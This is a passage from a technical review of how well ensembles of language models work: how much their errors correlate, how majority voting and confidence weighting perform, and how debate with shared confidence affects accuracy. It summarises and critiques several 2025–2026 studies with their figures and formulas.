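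Faulty questions can also produce shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But some of the hardest questions referred to a document missing from the prompt or to a court ruling from after the models' training, and one contained a contradictory option. Models can agree on a wrong answer to such a question without sharing a false belief.

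The majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time. Four models did better alone, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses would include the right option on 98.7% of four-option questions. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's inference that the models can collectively answer the questions.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, measured the share of questions that every model misses. This share limits the accuracy of any voting rule, because a vote can't choose an answer that no model gave. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, it was close to zero with multiple-choice options but clearly above zero when the models had to write their own answers. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated this share by a factor of 2.5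 to 8.3.

### Error rates and correlation

Researchers also measure shared error as a correlation. They give each model a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right, and then correlate the two lists. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this to models that judge whether claims are true. If two models wrongly accept a share *p₁* and *p₂* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is

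$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both models accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept 10.4%.

Choosing models from different families may not help much because, under the formula, a partner that makes more errors of its own can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using probes to read each model's judgment from its activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

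Measuring shared error normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without one. They ask two models about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The method misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because each model's answers are then consistent.

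### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how much shared errors weaken a whole panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen.

The paper calculates the correlation between the errors of every two judges and averages the 36 results. It then uses a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, in which *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* is the average correlation:

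$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges provided 1.96. If further judges were equally correlated, even an unlimited number would bring the total to no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The paper repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), questions about which of two hypotheses fits a story (AlphaNLI), and questions about which of two chatbot replies is better (RewardBench). The last column of the table gives the accuracy a majority vote would have if the judges' errors were independent.

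| Task | Majority vote | Votes weighted by accuracy | Best single judge | Majority vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the original pairs) | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every task. The comparison slightly favors the judge because it was identified after the results were known, but that advantage is too small to explain its 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

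Unanimous votes were also wrong more often than independent errors would explain. All nine judges chose the same label for 319 of the original pairs, and that label was wrong for 29 of them, or 9.1%, compared with the paper's estimate of about 0.02% for independent errors. Unanimous votes were still more reliable than votes with at least one dissent, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

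Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but that can't be the main explanation, because the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the human readers agreed. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason in writing lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94. Each of the three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60).

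The paper argues that no weighting scheme can recover the missing independence. Its stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the accuracy expected from independent judges. But this conclusion is too strong, because giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and the table shows that it would close 46% of the gap on SNLI. The accuracy weights probably did little because they were nearly equal. On the original pairs, for instance, every judge's accuracy was between 64% and 72%.

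The limit from Kish's formula also doesn't apply to weights that change from question to question, as confidence weights do. The majority was wrong on 280 of the original pairs, but all nine judges were wrong on only 51. At least one judge was right on the other 229, though perhaps sometimes by luck. Confidence might have helped to identify those right answers, but the paper could not test this because the judges answered these pairs with a single word.

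### When the lone model is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify when a lone dissenter is right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six datasets, debated for two rounds and then voted. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of them.

The majority vote was right 74.3% of the time. Choosing the right answer whenever at least one model gave it would have raised accuracy to 84.3%. On the other 16% or so of questions, no model was right after the debate.

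Greater agreement after the debate did not always mean greater accuracy. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, the paper's totals imply that unanimous answers were wrong on 30 of 182 questions (16%) and two-to-one majorities were wrong on 21 of 150 (14%). The models had read each other's answers by then, so some of the agreement may have come from persuasion.

Minority Sentinel is a small classifier, not a language model. It estimates the probability that the lone model is right and reverses the vote if that probability is above a threshold. He and colleagues evaluate it with two measures:

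$$\text{flip precision} = \frac{\text{right reversals}}{\text{right reversals}+\text{wrong reversals}}$$

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{right reversals}-\text{wrong reversals}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Net gain is the change in overall accuracy, so a method helps only if its flip precision is above 50%.

| Method | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Flip precision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
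| Always choose the lone answer | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |

The majority was correct in about three of every four splits, so a rule that favors dissenters needs strong evidence. GPT-4o's reversals were correct more often than random reversals would have been, but they still did more harm than good. Minority Sentinel found fewer of the lone correct answers but gained accuracy because it seldom overturned a correct majority.

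He and colleagues blame GPT-4o's losses on blind spots that it shares with the debating models, but its tendency to reverse votes may matter just as much. They used known answers to tune Minority Sentinel's threshold separately for each dataset, and allowed it to overturn at most 5% of correct majorities. GPT-4o had no such limit. They also tuned the thresholds on the same predictions they used to measure the gain, which probably inflates it. With one threshold for all six datasets, the gain was at most 1.08 points.

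The classifier uses 22 features, none of which is stated confidence. Ten describe behavior in the debate, such as whether the lone model kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often other models endorsed its reasoning. Four describe the voting pattern. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which rates the quality of each side's reasoning without seeing the right answer. Without GPT-4o's ratings, the gain was still 1.43 points. The method worked best on grade-school math, where all 11 of its reversals were right, and worst on commonsense questions, where three of five were right.

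Even a perfect classifier can't choose a right answer that no model gave. In these debates, at least one model gave the right answer in only 39% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, found a similar figure when they sampled single models repeatedly. They took 16 answers per question from each of three open models on 150 competition math questions. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time.

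Ma and Zhang therefore tested methods that produce new answers. In one, the model writes eight programs to solve the problem, and if at least six produce the same answer and it differs from the original vote, that answer replaces the vote. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and overturned no right ones. Replacing the programs with answers from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 per 100. But the combination never clearly beat the more accurate model alone, even when that model answered only eight times.

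### Agreement as a substitute for stated confidence

A system could ignore stated confidence and use agreement to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and recorded the share that matched the most common one.

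Agreement only weakly predicted whether the most common answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The table gives the results for GPQA. The last column shows how often the most common answer was wrong when at least 80% of the samples agreed on it.

| Model | Accuracy of most common answer | Results with at least 80% agreement | Error rate among those results |
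|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in writing | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, was the most consistent, but its consistent answers were often wrong. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, it was right 52% of the time, barely better than its overall 48%. Ding suggests that training after the initial stage may make a model repeat one answer more often without making that answer more accurate, but doesn't test this explanation.

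Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every ordering on only 35% of questions. Both models he tested this way chose option D less often than the other options, whatever it contained. A bias like this can make one model's repeated answers agree, or make several models that share the bias agree with each other, for reasons unrelated to the question.

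A smaller test suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models. On 88% of 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their general preferences for certain options would alone produce about five matches. Each model's samples also agreed strongly on these shared wrong answers, so checking either model's consistency would not have revealed the errors.

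These models are now several releases old, and Ding did not test OpenAI's reasoning models. The study also gives little reason to prefer stated confidence over agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the 50.

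Agreement was more useful for saving computation. In a simulation, stopping once the answers reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favorable to agreement between different models, using it both to choose answers and to decide when not to answer. In its analysis, how well this works depends mainly on low correlation between the models' errors.

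### Disagreement between different models

When a model repeats the same wrong answer, different models may still disagree with it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into an uncertainty score for written answers. They measure how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Let *s_own* be the average similarity among one model's answers to a question, and *s_others* the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. The score adds two parts:

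$$\underbrace{(1-s_{\text{own}})}_{\text{disagreement with itself}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{own}}-s_{\text{others}})}_{\text{extra disagreement with others}} = 1-s_{\text{others}}$$

Suppose a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another but 0.60 to other models' answers. The model's disagreement with itself is 0.05, so it would seem almost certain. Its disagreement with the other models adds 0.35, which brings the total uncertainty to 0.40.

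The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. Across all the models and tasks, AUROC rose from 0.707 with one model to 0.746 with five. The largest average gain, 0.15, came on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

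They also compared the total uncertainty score with a method that combines self-consistency and stated confidence. For Mistral 7B, the total uncertainty score had an average AUROC of 0.718 over eight datasets, and the combined method had 0.584. This comparison covers one small model, and stated confidence was much more informative in the newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested.

Disagreement is a poor sign of error when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of one article, for example, can differ as much as a right answer and a wrong one. Disagreement can also mislead when the other models are weaker. On grade-school math, Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models, and adding the others' answers lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626.

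The method also depends on the other models making different mistakes. In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh recommends choosing "models that are trained by different companies". That worked in these tests, but the most correlated judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also came from different companies. The answer format may explain part of the difference, because wrong answers in free text can vary in many ways, while two judges that both choose a wrong label from three options will often choose the same one.

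Disagreement can show that an answer needs checking, but it doesn't show which model is right. If only one model gives the right answer, that answer will look more uncertain than the others.

### What stated confidence could add

Every two-to-one split has the same vote count, so the count can't distinguish the 175 splits in which the lone model was right from the other 511. Stated confidence could help if the lone model, when right, stated higher confidence than the majority. No published study appears to have compared these confidence levels directly.

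A small difference would not be enough. Suppose a system chooses the lone answer whenever its confidence exceeds the majority's average, and the right side is more confident in 56% of splits. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that stated ratings separated right from wrong answers to the same question at roughly that rate. Such a system would then correct 98 wrong majorities but overturn 225 right ones, lowering overall accuracy by about 7 points. To break even, the right side would have to be more confident in 74.5% of splits. Reversing the vote only when the difference in confidence is large could work better, provided that large differences are more reliable than small ones.

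The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to infer people's ages from their written answers. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, and confidence was a much better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, with a correlation of 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. On this task, high confidence from Gemini would therefore be a poor reason to overrule two other models that agreed on a different answer.

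In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model checked its own answers. The quarter of answers it rated most likely to be true were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all its answers.

Some training methods can make a model's confidence more useful for voting. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* compared majority voting with confidence-weighted voting after three kinds of training. Weighting by confidence raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the paper's own method and by 0.4 points with ordinary reinforcement learning, but lowered it by 0.8 points with a third method, which left the model using only a few confidence levels. Each vote was among repeated answers from one model, so these results don't show whether a lone dissenting model's confidence can reveal an error that the other models share.

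## What happens when models see each other's confidence?

An ensemble can count confidence after its models have finished answering, or it can show each model the others' confidence and let it answer again. Most debates that share confidence follow the same steps:

1. Each model answers alone, giving its reasons and its confidence.
2. The system sends each model the other models' answers, reasons and confidence.
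3. Each model keeps or changes its answer and states its confidence again.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3, between one and four times in the studies below.
5. The system takes a vote on the last answers, or returns the one with the highest confidence.

Suppose one model answers A at 90% confidence and two answer B at 70%. If those two switch to A in step 3, the vote in step 5 is unanimous, so the weighting rule has no effect. The switch helps if the first model's 90% was justified, but otherwise it removes the two votes that could have corrected an error.

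### Exchange with and without visible confidence

The most direct test of visible confidence found no clear effect. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave small teams of models logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. The models could see each other's confidence in only some of the debates. Seeing it raised the share of characters identified correctly by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 6.

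In these tests, debate as a whole raised the share of six-character puzzles solved completely from 6% to 47%. But the models discussed the characters one at a time, which gave them much more room to reason, and the study had no control in which each model did that extra reasoning alone. Weaker models gave in to the group more easily. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34% of the time, while in one team the smaller Flash-Lite did so 3.6% of the time.

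Models can persuade each other to abandon correct answers even when they don't share confidence scores. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared majority votes before and after debate, using teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The vote after debate was less accurate in 21 of 30 comparisons. On MMLU, the accuracy of a team of two Llamas and one Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6%, even though Llama was the stronger model and had the majority. Debate improved accuracy in some comparisons, and the largest gain was 5.6 points, for a team with one of each model.

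### Ten copies of one model

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested debate with much better controls. Ten copies of a small model answered each question, then revised their answers twice. Each copy saw the other nine answers with their stated confidence and shortened reasons, listed from most to least confident. The group's answer was the most common one, with ties going to the answer with the highest total confidence.

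In the first control, each copy revised its own answer the same number of times without seeing the others. In the second, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems. Both controls ended with the same vote. GSM-Hard is a set of school math problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult MMLU subjects.

| Model | Questions | One copy, one attempt | Debate | Revision alone | Unrelated text |
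|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 8B | MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard, but revision alone did slightly better with less than a third of the tokens. Across the table, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revision alone and was never more accurate. The differences for Llama could be due to chance.

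The paper attributes much of this to conformity, reporting that copies adopted the majority's previous answer up to 85.5% of the time. That figure overstates how many copies changed their answers, because an appendix defines the measure as the share of copies whose answer matches the majority's, including copies that already agreed. The 85.5% comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where 87% of the copies gave the most common answer before seeing anything from the others.

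Qwen's results on GSM-Hard are better evidence of conformity. On average, 58% of the copies gave the most common answer at the start. That share rose to 73% when the copies revised alone and to 84% when they debated.

The teams also lost right answers. After debate, at least one Ministral copy had the right answer on 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, but the vote returned it on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. When the copies revised alone, the gap was still 18.7 points. On MMLU-Hard, revising alone left a larger gap than debate did for all three models, because the copies kept more varied answers.

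In 100 of 300 attempts at the same problems, Ministral succeeded when its copies revised alone but failed when they debated. At least one copy had started with the right answer in 96 of those 100 cases. In 56, most copies had, so a majority vote before the debate would have succeeded.

Ministral's losses on GSM-Hard seem to come from the extra text disrupting its arithmetic rather than from conformity. A copy with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others, but the copies ended up agreeing less than when they revised alone.

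### Confidence after a debate

The table shows what happened to stated confidence in the same experiment. The last three columns give the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones, in points.

| Model and questions | Mean confidence after debate | Accuracy of single copies after debate | Difference, debate | Difference, revision alone | Difference, unrelated text |
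|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 97.9 | 56.1% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 98.1 | 14.4% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 89.3 | 36.9% | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 95.1 | 59.9% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 98.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 84.7 | 43.8% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Ministral's average confidence of 98.1 at 14.4% accuracy is extreme, but debate did not cause it. When the copies revised alone, average confidence was within two points of these figures. But debate reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in all six rows. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity, though unrelated text reduced the difference about as much. Having other text to read may be enough to make a small model's confidence less informative.

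Confidence this uniform can't even break ties reliably. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's stated confidence averages about 95.7 for right answers and 94.3 for wrong ones. If four copies support each answer at those averages, the totals are about 383 and 377, and the wrong answer wins if one copy supporting the right answer states 85 instead. The average difference may also not hold between answers to the same question. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every copy stated the same confidence before the exchange, usually 100, so confidence could not break a tie.

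Weighting every vote by confidence would not help either, because after debate nine of the ten Qwen copies typically agreed on an MMLU-Hard answer. A lone copy with a stated confidence of 100 can't outvote nine copies that each state about 95.

These were small models, but a newer and larger model's confidence was also a weak indicator of whether it was right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, judged whether evidence supported a claim. Confidence after the exchange correlated at 0.69 with confidence before it, but at only 0.10 with being right. Judgments with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

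In this test, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better after the exchange, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.606. Ji had no control in which the copies reconsidered alone, so the exchange may not have caused the improvement. But on one set of claims, accuracy was 83.6% when the copies could see the earlier discussion and 78.8% when they couldn't, so reading it can help.

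Arguing for a fixed side can raise confidence too. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports on 60 policy debates in which models privately rated their chance of winning. The average rose from 73% to 83%, though the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. When models debated identical copies of themselves and the researchers told them their chance was exactly 50%, their ratings still rose from 50% to 57%. The models were trying to win rather than find a common answer, so the effect may differ in size in an ensemble.

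### Sharing corrected confidence

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, report more favorable results from ConfMAD, a system that pairs GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Before the debates, the researchers fit a correction to each model's confidence, usually with Platt scaling, on 200 to 1,000 separate questions from each dataset. During a debate, each model sees the corrected confidence beside every answer, with instructions to pay special attention to those numbers. The models take two turns each after their first answers, and then the system picks the answer with the higher confidence.

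The table gives accuracy with stated confidence. BIGGSM has long calculations, BBH has reasoning puzzles, and MATH has competition problems.

| GPT-4o-mini's partner | Questions | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Raw stated confidence | Corrected stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BIGGSM | 62.8% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama | BBH | 71.8% | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
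| Llama | MMLU | 82.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| Llama | MATH | 60.0% | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4 | BBH | 71.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| Phi-4 | MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Phi-4 | MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Debate with raw confidence scored an average of 2.4 points higher than debate without confidence, and correcting the confidence added another 1.2 points. Most of that 1.2-point gain came from the calculation problems and one set of puzzles. Phi-4 alone still did better on the calculation problems than any debate with GPT-4o-mini.

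Part of the gain comes from the final step, because without confidence the system picks an answer at random when the two models still disagree, which is an easy rule to beat. But with corrected stated confidence, both models in each pair also got more of their own final answers right on all four question sets, by an average of 3.3 points. This is the best evidence that models can make good use of each other's confidence.

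Lin and Hooi also looked at questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, and counted how often that model was the more confident one. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, excluding ties.

| Confidence | In the first answers | After one round of debate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, raw | 61% | 27% | 80.1% |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 67% | 57% | 83.5% |
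| Stated, raw | 67% | 62% | 82.9% |
| Stated, corrected | 66% | 56% | 83.4% |

With raw token probabilities, the wrong model had the higher confidence in 72 of the 99 disagreements that remained after one round. Choosing the more confident model in these cases would do much worse than a coin toss. Correcting the confidence scores avoided this, but confidence still wasn't a strong guide to which model was right.

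Correcting stated confidence helped less once the debate had begun. Across both pairs and all four question sets, corrected confidence was a better guide than raw confidence to which model was right in seven of eight comparisons of first answers, but in only three of eight after one round. A likely reason is that the researchers fitted the corrections only to answers the models had given alone. A model that states 80% after reading its partner's response may be right at a different rate from one that states 80% beforehand.

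Models can also misread each other's confidence scores. In an example from the paper, GPT-4o-mini accepts its partner's correct answer about ancient Chinese crops, citing a "high confidence score of 92", although the partner had reported 85 and then 84.

### Training models to use each other's confidence

Stating confidence well and responding well to other models' confidence are separate skills. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models in both. They start from a simple mathematical account of debate among identical copies. Let *p* be the chance that a copy gives the right answer and *S* the weight it attaches to its current view. It then reads a set of answers whose confidences add up to *W*, with a share *q* of that total attached to the right answer. Its new chance of being right is

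$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{S\,p + W\,q}{S + W}$$

If every answer has the same confidence, *q* is the share of answers that are right. For identical copies, that share equals *p* on average, so debate moves copies toward the right answer as often as away from it, and overall accuracy doesn't improve. If right answers tend to have higher confidence, *q* is larger than *p* on average and the copies become more accurate.

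Suppose a copy has *p* = 60% and *S* = 10, and it reads three right answers at 0.9 and two wrong ones at 0.5. Then *W* is 3.7, *q* is 2.7 / 3.7, or 73%, and the new *p* is 63.5%. If the confidences are swapped, so that the right answers have 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.9, *p* falls to 56.4%. Multiplying every confidence by the same factor leaves *q* unchanged, so it affects how far *p* moves but not whether it rises or falls. Doubling the confidences in the first case, for example, raises the new *p* from 63.5% to 65.5%. The formula assumes that models weigh answers by confidence, which is why the researchers trained them to do so.

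The training used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first stage rewarded confidence that matched correctness, and raised AUROC from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen and from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama. The second stage showed each model the answers and confidence of other copies, and rewarded both a correct revised answer and accurate confidence. At first the models learned to ignore the other copies and give only a final answer. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This encourages the language of discussion but doesn't ensure that a model has used the other copies' arguments.

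Five copies then debated for five rounds. Some debates began with five responses picked from ten samples to include as many different answers as possible. The table averages the paper's accuracy figures over six question sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Varied start, ordinary debate | 74.9% | 69.5% |
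| Varied start, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Ordinary debate did worse than the majority vote for both models, but debate after confidence training did better. Comparing the fourth and sixth rows best isolates the effect of confidence, because both include training and a varied start. In that comparison, confidence added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

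The gains over the majority vote are harder to interpret. Five copies debating for five rounds produce 25 answers, but the majority vote uses only five. The study also doesn't test a confidence-weighted vote on the trained models' first answers, which might provide some of the benefit without debate.

### Why the findings differ

Training probably explains why Bertalanič and Fortuna's results differ from those of Zhu and colleagues. The two studies had two models in common, and in both, ordinary debate among untrained copies did worse on average than a simpler method. Starting from varied answers was enough to put untrained copies slightly ahead of the majority vote, but the largest gains came after training made the models' confidence more informative and taught them to respond to it.

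ConfMAD needed no such training, but its models differed from each other and gave useful confidence from the start. When a pair disagreed in their first answers, the model that was right had the higher corrected confidence 58% to 85% of the time. Identical copies that nearly all state a confidence of 100 get almost no information from seeing each other's scores.

The losses in mixed teams of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral showed that using different models isn't enough by itself. When Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed two models, three of four debates ended with lower accuracy than a debate among copies of the better model, while the fourth ended 22.7 points higher. In the worst case, five Qwens and five Llamas scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard, against 58.8% for ten Qwens. The mixed team did almost as badly when every copy revised its answer alone, so most of the loss came from adding Llama's answers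 to the vote.

Model size explains less, since the trained models that benefited had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ConfMAD's Llama has 70 billion. In a smaller test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agreed even more after debate than the 7-billion-parameter copies did, but they still scored lower than when they revised alone (58.6% against 63.0%). A small reasoning model did benefit from debate on MMLU-Hard, scoring 90% against 87% for revision alone, but that is a difference of three questions in a hundred.

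Correcting the confidence scores mattered most for token probabilities, where the uncorrected scores pointed to the wrong model after one round. When models stated their confidence, ConfMAD got about two thirds of its gain from the uncorrected scores.

The studies also compare debate with different baselines. Lin and Hooi show that debate with confidence beats debate without it, but they don't test whether it beats letting each model revise alone, the control that did best in most of Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests. The favorable and unfavorable results could therefore both be right, since sharing confidence may improve debate but still leave it worse than revising alone.

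### What to record before the exchange

A system should save every model's answer and confidence before any model sees another's. Suppose three models answer B at 60% and two answer A at 90%. If the numbers are calibrated and the errors independent, the log-odds total is 4.39 for A and 1.22 for B, so the ensemble should choose A. After seeing each other's answers and confidence, all five models might answer B at 90%. The system could then recover A from the saved answers, but not by applying any formula to the final ones.

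The confidence that models state before a debate is also easier to correct, because a designer can fit the correction on questions each model answers alone. After a debate, their confidence needs a separate correction, fitted on debates between the same models under the same protocol.

A system that keeps the models' first answers can decide later whether the exchange helped. Elahi and colleagues return to a model's original answer unless debate has raised its confidence enough, and one of the signals Minority Sentinel uses is whether a lone model held its position. The first answers can also show which questions are worth debating. Ji trained a small classifier on the first verdicts, their confidence and the amount of disagreement. On one set of claims, debating every question scored 1.95 points below a single GPT-5 mini, while debating only the 5% that the classifier selected scored 0.58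 points above it.

A designer can test the exchange on questions with known answers by comparing four results: a vote on the first answers, the same vote weighted by first confidence, a vote after each model has revised alone, and a vote after debate. The first two need no extra queries once the answers are saved. The third needs as many replies as the debate, but with much shorter prompts. In every condition, the token limit must be high enough for models to finish their replies. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited replies on MMLU-Hard to 350 tokens, 82% of Ministral's last replies in the debate were unusable, mostly because they were cut off before giving an answer. Debate scored 26 points lower than revision alone at that limit, and raising it to 1,024 tokens cut the difference to three points.

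## Does a model that describes its doubts well know when it is wrong?

A thoughtful caveat is weak evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Models in an ensemble write reasons and caveats as well as numbers, and three separate properties affect how informative that text is. Accurate confidence matches how often the model is right. Faithful wording matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Articulate wording is fluent and plausible, regardless of the model's internal confidence or how often it is right.

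Suppose two models each answer ten history questions and get seven right. One ends every answer with the same sentence: "Records from this period are patchy and historians still disagree, so treat this date as provisional." The other adds only a confidence score, which is 90 on its right answers and 40 on its wrong ones. A reader can use these scores to separate all the right answers from the wrong ones. The first model's caveat is well written and may be true, but it can't help a reader choose between the answers because it appears on all of them.

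A model's wording can also be faithful to its internal confidence when its answer is wrong. For example, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in all 20 samples is being faithful when it writes "certainly", even though the capital is Canberra.

### Comparing words with internal confidence

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithfulness in 16 models on ten question sets. They split each response into separate claims, and a judge model rated how decisively the response expressed each one, from 0 to 1. For internal confidence, they sampled 20 more responses and recorded how consistently these supported the claim. If claim *n* has decisiveness *d_n* and internal confidence *c_n*, the faithfulness of a response with *N* claims is

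$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |d_n - c_n|$$

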